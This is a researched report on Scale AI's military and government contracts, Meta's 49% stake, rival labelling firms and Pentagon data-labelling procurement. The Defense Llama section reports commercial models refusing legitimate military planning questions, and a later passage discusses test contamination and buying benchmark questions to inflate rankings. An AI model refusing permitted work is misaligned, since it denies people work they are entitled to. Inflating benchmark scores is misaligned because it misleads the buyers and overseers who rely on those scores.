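Scale applied the same methods to military work. On 10 May 2023 it announced that it was putting a language model on a classified network for the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Scale claimed to be the first to do this (Intelligence Community News, *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*). The model was part of Donovan, a platform that helps staff search large collections of documents and plan operations. Scale said it would keep improving Donovan through RLHF.

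That last feature could make Donovan hard for the Army to replace. If officers correct its answers and Scale trains on the corrections, the system gradually adapts to the unit's work. A competitor would need permission to run on the same network and would start without those corrections, unless the Army had made sure it could transfer them.

In February 2024 the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, gave Scale a one-year contract to work out how to test language models for military use. Language models are harder to test than image detectors, whose errors an official can count using pictures they weren't trained on. A language model might summarise the lessons of a military exercise in five different ways, all factually sound, and a small change of wording can alter the meaning.

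DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) describes Scale's plan to write prompts and suitable answers with military staff. Several layers of reviewers would then check that each answer was as good as one from a competent member of the armed forces. The resulting "holdout" set would stay out of the models' training data. Scale would test existing models on it and write a model card for each, a short document explaining the model's suitable uses and how well it performs. Eventually, officials would get a warning whenever a model strayed from the subjects Scale had tested it on.

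### Defense Llama

In November 2024 Scale announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for military and intelligence staff that ran only inside Donovan. The product grew partly out of Scale's testing work. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, said that models on secure military networks still refused to answer questions about warfare because their developers had trained them for the general public. He said an officer planning an exercise will slam the laptop shut if the model replies, "You should seek a diplomatic solution."

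Scale's team trained Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. They used demonstrations to teach it the content and RLHF to improve the tone, since early answers could sound like social media. The team built many of its examples from intelligence agencies' existing style guides for reports. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) suggests using the model to work out how an enemy might attack an American base and how to respond.

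Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama next to an unnamed commercial model. He asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered the target's hardness, its distance from civilians and the time available. The commercial model returned an apology and a refusal. He also asked about Iran's tactics against coalition forces. Defense Llama described missiles, cyber warfare and armed groups, and the commercial model refused again.

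The demonstration shows that Scale had reduced refusals. It is poor evidence that Defense Llama gave good advice, because Scale chose the questions and DefenseScoop's account includes no measure of accuracy. A fluent but wrong answer about munitions is worse than a refusal, because it could kill people rather than just waste an officer's time.

Meta was already an investor in Scale (Fortune, 2024), so Scale was selling the government a modified version of an investor's model. Scale had also been paid to work out how the Pentagon should evaluate such models. It therefore had overlapping interests well before Meta bought its much larger stake.

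### The AI Safety Institute and Thunderforge

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, made its first agreements with AI companies in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* names only Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release, though some accounts also list Scale among the first to sign. At the time, Scale belonged to a much broader consortium of companies and researchers that helped the institute develop guidelines.

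Scale became the institute's first outside evaluator in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two were to design tests together in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models, which was useful to small developers that could not get the institute's attention. Taking part was voluntary, and the arrangement was a weak check on safety because developers could choose not to show the government their results.

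The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Scale made a similar agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale to lead work on a planning system called Thunderforge. Military planners have to read reports from many sources, draft several possible courses of action and compare them, often in a hurry. Thunderforge was meant to summarise the reports, draft plans and orders, and play out the options in simulated war games. It would then set out each option's advantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025).

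Microsoft provided language models for Thunderforge, and the defence company Anduril provided its Lattice software for modelling and simulation. Scale provided AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and promised in *Introducing Thunderforge* (Scale AI, 2025) that people would always oversee them. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon did not disclose the contract's value (Defense One, 2025).

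Thunderforge was very different work for Scale from drawing boxes around vehicles. An error in a draft plan goes straight to an officer, who may have little time to check it, whereas an error in a label affects one of many examples that a model learns from. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, also lists Scale's "test and evaluation expertise" as part of the system, so Scale was helping to test a product it was leading.

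### One firm as supplier and tester

Scale's head of research, Bing Liu, told Dzieza and Field that evaluations show developers where their models lack data. Ideally, the developers then buy that data from Scale. A tester that also sells data earns more when it finds faults, especially ones its own annotators can fix. This is probably better than an incentive to overlook faults, but it could draw attention away from problems that more data will not solve. When Scale tests its own applications, it has a reason to want good results.

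A test can also mislead unintentionally if the same people write its questions and the training data, because similar questions can end up in both. Suppose a model would normally score 60% on a 200-question test, but 40 of the questions are so close to its training data that it gets them all right. Its score rises to 68%, and a buyer would then choose it over a better model that scored 65% without any such overlap. 硅星人 also relays reports that people in the industry deliberately cheat by buying test questions to push models up the rankings.

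Mistakes shared by the training data and the test are harder to detect. If Scale's guidelines misinterpret a piece of military doctrine, a model trained on them will give the wrong answer, and a test based on the same guidelines will mark it correct. Similarly, comparing two annotators' labels won't reveal an error if both label a fuel tank as a grain silo. The public accounts of Scale's contracts do not suggest that it has skewed a test.

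Having one firm do several of these jobs has practical advantages. Scale found in testing that models were refusing legitimate military questions, and it already knew how to retrain a model to fix that. On secret work, each additional firm also needs its own clearances and increases the number of people who see the secrets. GovConWire reported that a later Pentagon agreement with Scale combined data preparation, Donovan and tools for testing models on networks up to top secret.

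Scale AI also argues that without outside testers, governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive. Britain nonetheless began building its own testing team in November 2023, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes that team as one of the largest of its kind in the world. A government team does not sell data or software to the companies whose models it tests, but it does compete with firms such as Scale for people with rare skills. Christina Knight, Scale's head of safety evaluations in 2025, had been a senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*).

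A government agency that gets its data, software and tests from one firm also becomes more dependent on that firm. The agency could lose all three at once, and would then have to choose a replacement without the tests it normally uses to compare products.

As a safeguard, Scale has proposed that outside evaluators build and run the tests, while government agencies decide what they need to know and interpret the results. Officials would make the final judgement, but they could not easily tell if the questions were badly chosen. Scale's earlier arrangements with the government were better in this respect, because military staff were to help write and judge the answers in the Pentagon's tests, and the AI Safety Institute was to help design the tests that developers would take.

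A stricter safeguard would forbid a firm from testing models it helped train or applications it sells. There is a precedent in accounting, where US law has since 2002 barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit. But Scale has worked with OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, among others, so a strict ban would have left it with few leading models to test. A less restrictive option is for the agency to write some of the questions itself, keep them from the contractor and run them with its own staff. If a model does much worse on those questions than on the contractor's, and the two sets are about equally hard, the agency has reason to investigate.

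## June 2025: Meta buys 49% of Scale AI, and rival developers leave

In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale was building software and testing models for the US government, and supplying data to several of Meta's main competitors. Some of those competitors began to leave within days.

### What Meta bought

Most accounts put the price at $14.3 billion, though Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported around $15 billion in cash. A price of $14.3 billion for 49% implies the whole company was worth just over $29 billion, about twice its valuation a year earlier.

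Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. An ordinary shareholder with 49% could come close to choosing the board and often block a sale of the company, but these shares give Meta neither power. For accounting purposes, Meta treats the stake as giving it no significant influence over Scale's operations.

Meta also wanted to recruit people after its Llama 4 models disappointed in April. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to run a new Meta laboratory working on "superintelligence", a loose term for AI that surpasses human intelligence. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* compares the deal with three from 2024, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI without buying the companies outright. According to the article, Meta also received priority access to Scale's data operations.

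Wang kept ties with Scale after the deal. Scale AI (2026) quoted him as chairman of the board when it appointed Francis deSouza, a Google Cloud executive, as chief executive in July 2026. In December, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) still listed him as chairman, and as chief AI officer at Meta. It also gave Scale's latest confirmed valuation as $29 billion, so apparently no investor had publicly valued the company again in the 18 months since the deal.

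### Customers leave within days

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. In the week of the deal, Google was talking to several of Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

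| Customer | Spending with Scale | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $150 million in 2024 | Planned to leave on all its key contracts |
| OpenAI | Far less than Google | Confirmed that it was phasing Scale out |
| Microsoft | Not public | Backing away |
| xAI | Not public | Looking for a way out |

Only OpenAI confirmed its decision. The accounts of the other developers' decisions come from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep working with Scale because it did not want to shut out suppliers whenever they were acquired. Less than a week later, a spokesperson told Metz about the phase-out.

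Meta's competitors feared that Scale would expose their research plans and unreleased products to Meta. Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data, and no public evidence shows that it passed anything on. But customers have no good way to check such a promise, and even a small risk could be expensive. If Google had estimated a 1% chance each year of a leak causing $10 billion in damage, its expected loss would have been $100 million a year, half of what it planned to pay Scale for the data.

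Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of Scale's competitor Turing, told Reuters that neutrality had become essential for the leading AI developers. Turing stood to gain business from developers leaving Scale. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* similarly argues that neutrality is now part of what a labelling firm sells. On this view, a firm can suddenly become less valuable as a supplier even if its annotators, software and prices stay the same.

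The break may not have been complete. In July 2026 Scale still described its data business as underpinning the work of many major AI developers, though it had an interest in saying so and did not name them. That December it cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, and *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) listed OpenAI and Google among the developers the team served. The two companies may have kept some projects with Scale or come back, or the description of the team may be out of date.

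### The July layoffs

On 16 July 2025, about five weeks after the deal, Scale dismissed 200 employees, or 14% of its staff. It also cut 500 contractors worldwide, according to GovTech. Most of the dismissed employees worked in data labelling. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reported that the unit producing chatbot training data shrank from 16 teams to five.

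Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told staff that Scale had expanded this unit too quickly and become too bureaucratic. He also mentioned "shifts in market demand" and wrote that the new structure would help win back customers who had slowed down their work. Both explanations could be true, because a unit that had grown too fast would have been in trouble eventually, and losing Google's orders would have made that happen sooner. The public figures do not show how many of the 200 jobs depended on the customers who left.

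Scale planned to hire in the units serving businesses and governments. That September, Droege told an audience in Washington that Scale had grown every month since the deal and that its applications business brought in $200 million to $300 million, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). He called the older data business "very, very large" but gave no figure.

Scale's revenue could have fallen sharply in June and still have grown every month since. If a company's monthly revenue falls from $100 million to $60 million and then grows by 5% a month, it is still below $70 million after three months. Scale has not published the figures needed to tell whether this happened.

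### Surge, Mercor and Handshake grow

Surge AI already had more revenue than Scale, with $1.2 billion in 2024. It had only about 110 employees in 2025 because its labellers are contractors who find work through its website, DataAnnotation. Edwin Chen, the founder, still owned about 75% of the company in September 2025. A few weeks after the Meta deal, Surge was discussing its first outside investment, at a valuation of up to $25 billion.

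Chen's ownership made Surge attractive to developers leaving Scale, since no competitor held a share of it. But Chen alone could sell control of the company, and if the buyer were another competitor, those developers could face the same problem again. Surge also faces a proposed class action in California from workers who argue that it should treat annotators as employees. If they won, Surge's labels would probably cost more.

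Mercor grew the fastest. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later. Sacra's estimates for 2026 are $2 billion in June and $3 billion at the end of October. For a growing company, annualised revenue is higher than revenue over the past year. Mercor took in about $360 million in all of 2025, less than half its annualised figure at the end of that year. All these amounts are gross, so they include the part of customers' payments that Mercor passes on to its experts.

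Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight". Manu Sharma, who runs Labelbox, expected customers leaving Scale to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both companies had an interest in making the departures sound large.

The Meta deal accounts for only part of this growth. Google had been spreading its work among more suppliers for over a year, and OpenAI was already winding down its work with Scale and relying more on Mercor. The deal sped up a change that had begun when developers started paying for lawyers, doctors and engineers. It is hard to say by how much, because none of the competitors has published how much of its new revenue came from former Scale customers.

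Still, the industry had plenty of room to expand. Mercor's annualised revenue rose by about $725 million during 2025, more than three times what Google had planned to spend with Scale that year. Some of that money bought different work from what Scale had been doing for Google, so the comparison shows that new capacity can appear quickly, but not that it was equivalent to Scale's.

### What a stake without votes can influence

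Meta cannot use its shares to elect Scale's directors. But Wang, a senior Meta executive, chairs the board and can vote there regardless of Meta's shares. As chairman, he owes a legal duty to Scale and would normally step out of decisions in which Meta has a separate interest. It is harder to tell when he should step out of general decisions, such as which businesses to expand, that also affect Meta's competitors.

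Meta is also a customer of Scale, and a customer can influence a supplier without owning any of it. If Scale found 50 radiologists who could write rubrics, priority access might let Meta book all of them before another developer could order, and that developer would see only a longer wait or a higher price. Public accounts do not describe how the priority access works.

Owning 49% of the profits gives Meta some reason to protect Scale's other business, though probably a weak one. If Scale made a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of sales, losing Google's planned $200 million would have cost it $40 million in profit, and Meta's share of that loss would have been just under $20 million. Meta could easily consider a useful fact about Google's next model worth more than that, so competitors could not rely on Meta's financial interest to protect their secrets.

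The employees who followed Wang to Meta presumably also knew which skills Scale's other customers had been paying to improve. That knowledge probably lost most of its value within about a year as the models changed. By leaving, Meta's competitors could only stop Scale from learning more.

For government customers, the stake worsened an existing conflict of interest. After June 2025, Meta, which develops the Llama language models, owned nearly half of a company that tested language models for the government. Scale's largest investor could now lose from a low score for a Llama model and gain from a low score for another company's model. There is no public sign that Scale has adjusted a score. The simplest precaution is for an agency to have someone else test Meta's models and those of its closest competitors.

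The stake probably also limits who would buy the rest of Scale. Google or OpenAI would be unlikely to want a company in which Meta collects 49% of the profits. If Scale ran into serious trouble, Meta would be one of the few natural buyers.

### The reviews that Meta avoided

CNBC reported that Meta chose a 49% stake to avoid the regulatory risks of buying the whole company, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). Meta had good reason to be careful, because a trial in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had ended two weeks earlier. Meta won that case in November.

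The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US government before large purchases of voting shares or assets and then wait, usually for 30 days. In 2025 it generally applied to deals above $126.4 million, and a purchase of voting shares the size of Meta's investment would have been more than a hundred times that. Shares without votes are exempt. Meta completed the deal within days of the first reports of an agreement, which is consistent with there having been no waiting period. If Meta's shares were convertible into voting shares, Meta would normally have to notify the government before converting them.

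A deal that is exempt from notification can still be illegal. The Clayton Act forbids buying even part of a company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, and the government can sue after a deal has closed. The 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department specifically cover minority stakes, including the risk that a part-owner will influence a company or gain access to competitors' sensitive information, which is close to what Google is said to have feared. Without a notification, however, regulators have to find out about a deal themselves and then try to undo it.

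The Clayton Act also bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. This would apply to Wang only if Meta and Scale compete. Meta buys labels but does not sell them, so in that business it is Scale's customer rather than its competitor. Whether they compete would be less clear if both sold AI software to the same government agencies.

Foreign-ownership rules did not apply because Meta is American. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for national security risks. If a company works with critical technology or sensitive personal data, CFIUS can also review some minority stakes that come with a board seat or access to sensitive technical information. The Pentagon separately checks contractors with security clearances for foreign ownership, control or influence. If a French or Japanese company had bought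 the same stake and its head of AI had chaired Scale's board, the purchase could have faced both reviews.

Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, together with the related agreements, counted as a merger, although it then cleared the deal. American law required no equivalent automatic check of Meta's purchase. None of these American reviews covers whether a change of domestic owner could interrupt an agency's supply of labels. An agency that wants to be consulted before its supplier sells half of the company to an AI developer has to write that into the contract.

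### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They take each firm's market share as a percentage, square it and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The table uses reported 2024 revenues, including about $300 million for Turing, a figure Buteau takes from Reuters. The right-hand columns add a hypothetical $2 billion of sales, split equally among 100 small firms.

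| Firm | Revenue, 2024 | Share, three firms only | Squared | Share, wider market | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | $1.2 billion | 50.6% | 2,564 | 27.5% | 754 |
| Scale | $870 million | 36.7% | 1,348 | 19.9% | 396 |
| Turing | $300 million | 12.7% | 160 | 6.9% | 47 |
| 100 small firms | $2 billion (hypothetical) | – | – | 45.8% in total | 21 |
| **Index** | | | **about 4,070** | | **about 1,200** |

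Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The three-firm market is as concentrated as one with about two and a half equal firms, and the wider market as one with about eight. Whether the same three companies look like a tight oligopoly or part of a fairly ordinary industry depends on what else belongs in the market. About $1.2 billion of sales by small firms would be enough to bring the index below 1,800.

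The true figure for 2024 was probably below 1,800. Appen had $273 million of revenue in 2023, and dozens of smaller firms sold labelled data for cars, shops and hospitals. Hovde's estimate that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on labelling also suggests a total well above the three firms' $2.4 billion in revenue. But some of that spending may go to a developer's own staff, and not all of the three firms' revenue came from labelling, since Scale's included software and government work.

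Regulators define a market by asking whether a 5% price rise by all the firms in the proposed market, acting together, would drive away enough customers to be unprofitable. It probably would if the firms drew boxes around cars, since many other companies can do that. There may be few alternatives to rubrics written by heart surgeons, so the market for them could be very small and concentrated. The test also depends on whether developers can hire their own annotators. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many AI developers wanted to do this to keep their data secure.

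Market shares also change too quickly for one year's index to be a good guide. Mercor was too small to matter much in 2024, but it soon became one of the largest suppliers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, compared with Scale's average of $435 million per half-year in 2024, though the two companies may count revenue differently.

Meta's purchase did not change the index, because Meta was not selling labels. The deal joined a buyer and a supplier, which is known in merger law as a vertical deal. The index helps show whether suppliers could raise prices together, but it does not measure the danger that worried Google, that a competitor had bought a stake in Google's supplier.

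For a programme that needs labels, the way it divides its own work among suppliers is more informative than the concentration of the whole market. If Google's total spending was close to Hovde's $1 billion, the $200 million it had planned for Scale was about a fifth. Losing that share would have been disruptive but not disastrous, especially since Google already had other suppliers. An agency that buys all its labels from one firm has an index of 10,000 for its own purchases, however many other firms are in the market.

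### Suppliers depend on a few customers

Labelling firms often depend more on their customers than their customers depend on them. In the first half of 2026, Mercor earned roughly $559 million, or 91% of its revenue, from AI model developers and about $55 million from all other customers. The Information reported that Mercor's largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

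The documents do not show how the $559 million divides among them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each accounted for a quarter of it, losing any one would cost Mercor about $140 million in half a year, or 23% of its revenue. Appen lost a larger share of its revenue when Google left in 2024. In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein describes this concentration of revenue as a risk to Mercor's business.

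If Mercor lost a customer, its experts would bear some of the damage. Mercor pays most of them for particular projects, so its costs fall when the projects stop. That makes the company less likely to collapse after losing a customer, but a developer that pauses its orders for six months may return to find that the experts who knew its guidelines have taken other work.

Dependence on a few customers also weakens a labelling firm in negotiations. A developer with a dozen suppliers can demand lower prices or exclusive use of a dataset, while the firm may have only four or five possible buyers for work on that scale. Firms can reduce this dependence by finding customers elsewhere, and by 2026 some American firms were selling to Chinese developers.

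This is a risk for governments that use the same firms, because an agency usually provides only a small part of a firm's income. If two or three AI developers leave, the firm may cut engineers who work for both kinds of customer, close offices or look for a buyer, even if the agency is satisfied and pays on time. Scale had Meta's backing and chose to expand its government work after the deal, but a smaller firm without a rich investor might have had to drop such work.

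### What the quick exit proves

Google could begin moving its work within a week of the deal because its contracts allowed it and it already had other suppliers. Neither Google nor OpenAI has reported a model delay from leaving Scale. Together with Mercor's growth, this is strong evidence that a frontier developer can do without any one large labelling firm if it has kept using others.

The episode is weaker evidence about the sudden loss of a supplier. Scale did not close in June 2025, and customers could finish one project while starting the next somewhere else. A bankruptcy or court order could stop all of a supplier's projects on the same day. The evidence also concerns spending, which is easier to observe than quality. Buteau argues that buyers should compare the cost per accepted label, because cheap work can need a lot of correction. A new supplier might deliver as many rubrics as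 Scale but take months to deliver as many usable ones.

Government customers had no similar reason to leave, since the Pentagon does not compete with Meta. Reuters' sources expected Scale's government clients to stay, and Scale won new defence contracts that summer. Neither their staying nor Google's departure shows whether agencies were locked in to Scale, or how quickly they could have replaced it.

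Replacing a supplier would probably take longer in classified work. Google could give a new firm access to its data as soon as they had signed a contract, but a firm that labels secret images needs a company clearance, cleared annotators, an approved building and permission to run its software on a secret network. Getting all of these can easily take months, and hiring more people does not speed up most of the steps. A competitor that already has them could start sooner if it has enough cleared staff to spare.

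An agency also has to follow purchasing rules. Google's managers could simply decide to move an order to another supplier, but an agency may need to find money in an existing budget, invite bids and deal with a protest from a losing company before work starts. It can sometimes skip the bidding in an emergency, but the clearances still take time.

Google also protected itself by giving work to several firms at once. This is harder on a secret programme because each extra firm exposes the secrets to more people. The classes and guidelines might be easy to hand over to a new firm, but experienced annotators are harder to move unless the new firm can hire them and get their clearances transferred.

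## September 2025 to May 2026: How the US government buys labels

Three months after Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, two parts of the Pentagon made long-term arrangements for data labelling. NGA moved Project Maven's labelling work from Scale to Enabled Intelligence, a small Virginia company founded in 2020. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, signed a five-year agreement with Scale.

### Sequoia

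On 30 September 2024, NGA invited bids for its new labelling contract, Sequoia, which would be worth up to $708 million and go to a single winner (NGA, 2024). It posted the full terms on a classified website, so firms without cleared staff could not read them.

Under Sequoia, NGA agrees the terms once and then orders labels as it needs them. Many are for Maven's image recognition, but other Pentagon and intelligence programmes can use the contract too, and it also covers language processing and models that automate office work. In Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*, Enabled Intelligence's chief executive, Peter Kant, described work ranging from military equipment to coastlines and wildfire damage. NGA can place orders for three years, with one option to extend by four years, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data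 labeling contract*.

NGA chose Enabled Intelligence in September 2025, but a government shutdown delayed the announcement until November. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) named Scale as a losing bidder. Scale told Observer that its team had worked on the programme for four years, so that work would have started in about 2021. Kant credits his company's accuracy for the win. NGA has not made its reasons public, and price may have mattered as much.

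Enabled Intelligence is responsible to NGA for the whole contract but shares the work with partners, including the defence company BAE Systems and Vantor, the successor to DigitalGlobe, which helped build the xView dataset. In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence added Seekr, which makes AI agents to speed up labelling and quality checks, according to *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026).

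### Scale's agreement with the CDAO

The CDAO used an "other transaction", an agreement that lets the Pentagon buy from technology companies without following most of its usual purchasing rules. It followed two and a half years of prototype agreements, according to *From Prototype to Production*, which Harris (2025) wrote for Scale. The agreement had a ceiling of $100 million. A first project committed $40.7 million to preparing the Pentagon's data for AI, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon*.

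The agreement covers much more than labels. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) lists three main products: the Data Engine, the GenAI Platform and Donovan. The Data Engine combines labels from Scale's annotators in St. Louis with software for building image-recognition models. The GenAI Platform lets government staff adapt and test language models. All three products are available on unclassified, secret and top secret networks.

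Any part of the Pentagon can send money to a central contracting office and start its own project with Scale, without inviting other bids. Scale has agreed its prices in advance, with discounts for volume, and the CDAO pays part of the cost. The CDAO's share is not public, but if Scale charged $1 million for a project and the CDAO paid a fifth, an Army unit would pay $800,000. A competitor would have to beat that price by enough to make up for months of bidding.

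In May 2026, eight months after the first agreement, the CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's government business, said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of that agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

| | Sequoia | CDAO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Enabled Intelligence, with partners | Scale AI |
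| Work | Labels, mainly for imagery | Data preparation, model tools and applications |
| Users | NGA and other defence and intelligence programmes | Any part of the Pentagon |
| Length | Three years, plus a four-year option | Five years |
| Ceiling | $708 million | $100 million, later $500 million |
| Average per year at the ceiling | $101 million | $20 million, later $100 million |
| Money known to be committed | Not public | $40.7 million for the first project |

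### What the ceilings are worth

A ceiling limits what the government can spend but does not commit it to spending anything, as Scale's 2022 testing agreement showed. According to NGA, one of its computing contracts, from 2021, has a ceiling of $4.5 billion and a guaranteed minimum of $5 million, about 0.1% of the ceiling.

NGA and the other users could therefore spend at most $101 million a year on average through Sequoia. At the price of Scale's one-year, $24 million bridge contract, seven years of labels would cost $168 million, less than a quarter of Sequoia's ceiling. NGA had good reason to set the ceiling high, since it could not know how much other agencies would order.

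Judging by staff numbers, spending seems to have started well below the average of $101 million a year. Scale's earlier Army contract cost roughly $178,000 a year per full-time worker, based on HigherGov's staffing estimate. At that rate, $101 million a year would pay for nearly 570 people. Enabled Intelligence had 150 employees in Virginia in October 2026, and some of them worked for commercial customers. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the company's partners and any staff in other states, and software may do more of the work than it did under the Army contract.

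In eight months at an even pace, the Pentagon would have used about $13 million of the original $100 million in Scale's agreement. It probably used more, because Scale said demand had exceeded the whole amount, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026). But "demand" might include projects that officials were still discussing, and only the first commitment has a published price.

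The Army can also use the $500 million agreement to buy things other than labels, such as Donovan licences.

### Fifteen months to replace Scale

NGA's switch from Scale to Enabled Intelligence is the best public evidence of how long a government takes to change labelling firms while the old one is still working. NGA announced Scale's bridge contract on 29 July 2024 and invited bids for Sequoia two months later. It took about a year to choose a winner, and Enabled Intelligence did most of its hiring in late October and early November 2025, about 15 months after the bridge contract was announced.

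A bridge contract weakens the agency's bargaining position, because usually only the current supplier can continue the work without a break, and it knows that. Bridges can last much longer than the name implies. In 2022, NGA gave the defence company Raytheon a bridge contract that could run for three and a half years and cost $131 million.

Scale's one-year bridge contract would have ended in about July 2025, before NGA had chosen a successor. NGA presumably extended the contract or relied on labels it already had.

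NGA had already paid the new supplier, Enabled Intelligence, about $995,000 between 2021 and 2023 to try out ways of preparing and labelling data, according to Inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award*. This work cost less than a twentieth as much as the bridge contract. Through it, NGA learned how a second firm worked and helped that firm become a credible bidder.

The switch supports the view that labelling firms are replaceable, even in classified work. Scale had several years' experience on Maven and far more money than the winner, and it still lost. But NGA had 15 months, a cooperative incumbent and a successor it already knew. If Scale had closed suddenly in July 2024, NGA could have shortened the competition, but it would still have had to wait for the new annotators to be ready.

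### Why choose one firm?

Under US law, agencies should generally choose several winners for large ordering contracts and must justify in writing a decision to choose only one. NGA often chooses several. In May 2023, it selected 13 companies to compete for up to $900 million of imagery analysis over seven years.

A single supplier makes more sense for labels. Two firms might disagree about when a damaged aircraft still counts as an aircraft, and a model trained on both sets of labels would learn an inconsistent rule. With one firm, NGA explains its guidelines only once and approves one set of software. Large, steady orders also make it worthwhile for the firm to build secure rooms and train staff.

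The drawback is that no competitor has a team working on current Maven images, so rival bidders in 2028, when the three-year period ends, will know less about the work than Enabled Intelligence does. The company may also feel less pressure to cut prices or fix mistakes quickly, because NGA does not hold a new competition for each order.

Although NGA's contract with Enabled Intelligence is a single award, a contract of this type normally obliges an agency to buy only a small minimum and lets it buy elsewhere. NGA is part of the Pentagon, so it could apparently order labels from Scale through the CDAO's agreement without a new competition. The two contracts give the Pentagon two large suppliers with experience of secret work. This protection against relying on one supplier will weaken as Scale's former Maven annotators move to other projects and the guidelines change.

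### Why cleared annotators are scarce

Annotators on classified work need security clearances, which normally require US citizenship. That rules out most of the people worldwide who label commercial images. An employer has to sponsor each applicant for a job that needs the clearance, and the employer needs its own clearance, sponsored by an agency or another cleared company. In recent years a top secret clearance has typically taken around eight months. A secret clearance is usually quicker, and some applicants get a temporary one within weeks.

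Firms also have to label top secret images in a room with controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and a ban on mobile phones. Building one and getting it approved commonly takes a year or more, although a firm can sometimes rent space or work in a government building. Finally, security officials have to approve the labelling software before anyone can use it on a secret network. Approval often takes six months or longer, and major updates may need another review.

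Some of these steps can happen at the same time. If a room takes 12 months, clearances take eight, and the software takes another six once the room is ready, the firm can start after 18 months. Getting the clearances faster would not help, because the room and the software together take longer. A firm that already had a room could start after eight months, and one with everything in place would need only the time to train its annotators.

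Cleared workers are also expensive. Someone with a top secret clearance can often earn more as an analyst or engineer than by labelling aircraft in images, so a labelling firm may lose workers soon after they are cleared.

Some labels for secret programmes are unclassified. Commercial satellite companies sell unclassified images, and an annotator without a clearance can label a runway in one of them. NGA may still not want that annotator to see the full list of object classes.

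### Enabled Intelligence's workforce

Enabled Intelligence once had 25 employees and planned to hire 117 more, according to Technical.ly. Its founder had funded most of its growth without outside investors. By November 2025 it had more than 130 employees, 60% of them neurodivergent, which includes people with autism. Kant told Observer that many neurodivergent people are unusually good at concentrating on detail and recognising patterns, and that employers overlook them. The company does all its labelling in-house, offers flexible hours and employs a full-time coach for autistic staff.

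The company's workforce doubled in the last week of October 2025 and again by early November. If the 130 employees were counted after both doublings, the company had about 33 when it won a contract worth up to $708 million.

The company could grow that quickly because it had already found and trained people. Candidates take an online labelling test and then attend a boot camp on satellite and aerial images, according to ArcaMax. Melwood, a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities for technical jobs, says more than 130 people have graduated from the boot camp it runs with the company. Dozens of them later got paid internships or longer-term jobs there. Kant waited for NGA's confirmation before hiring, then called people who had been waiting and asked whether they could start on Tuesday.

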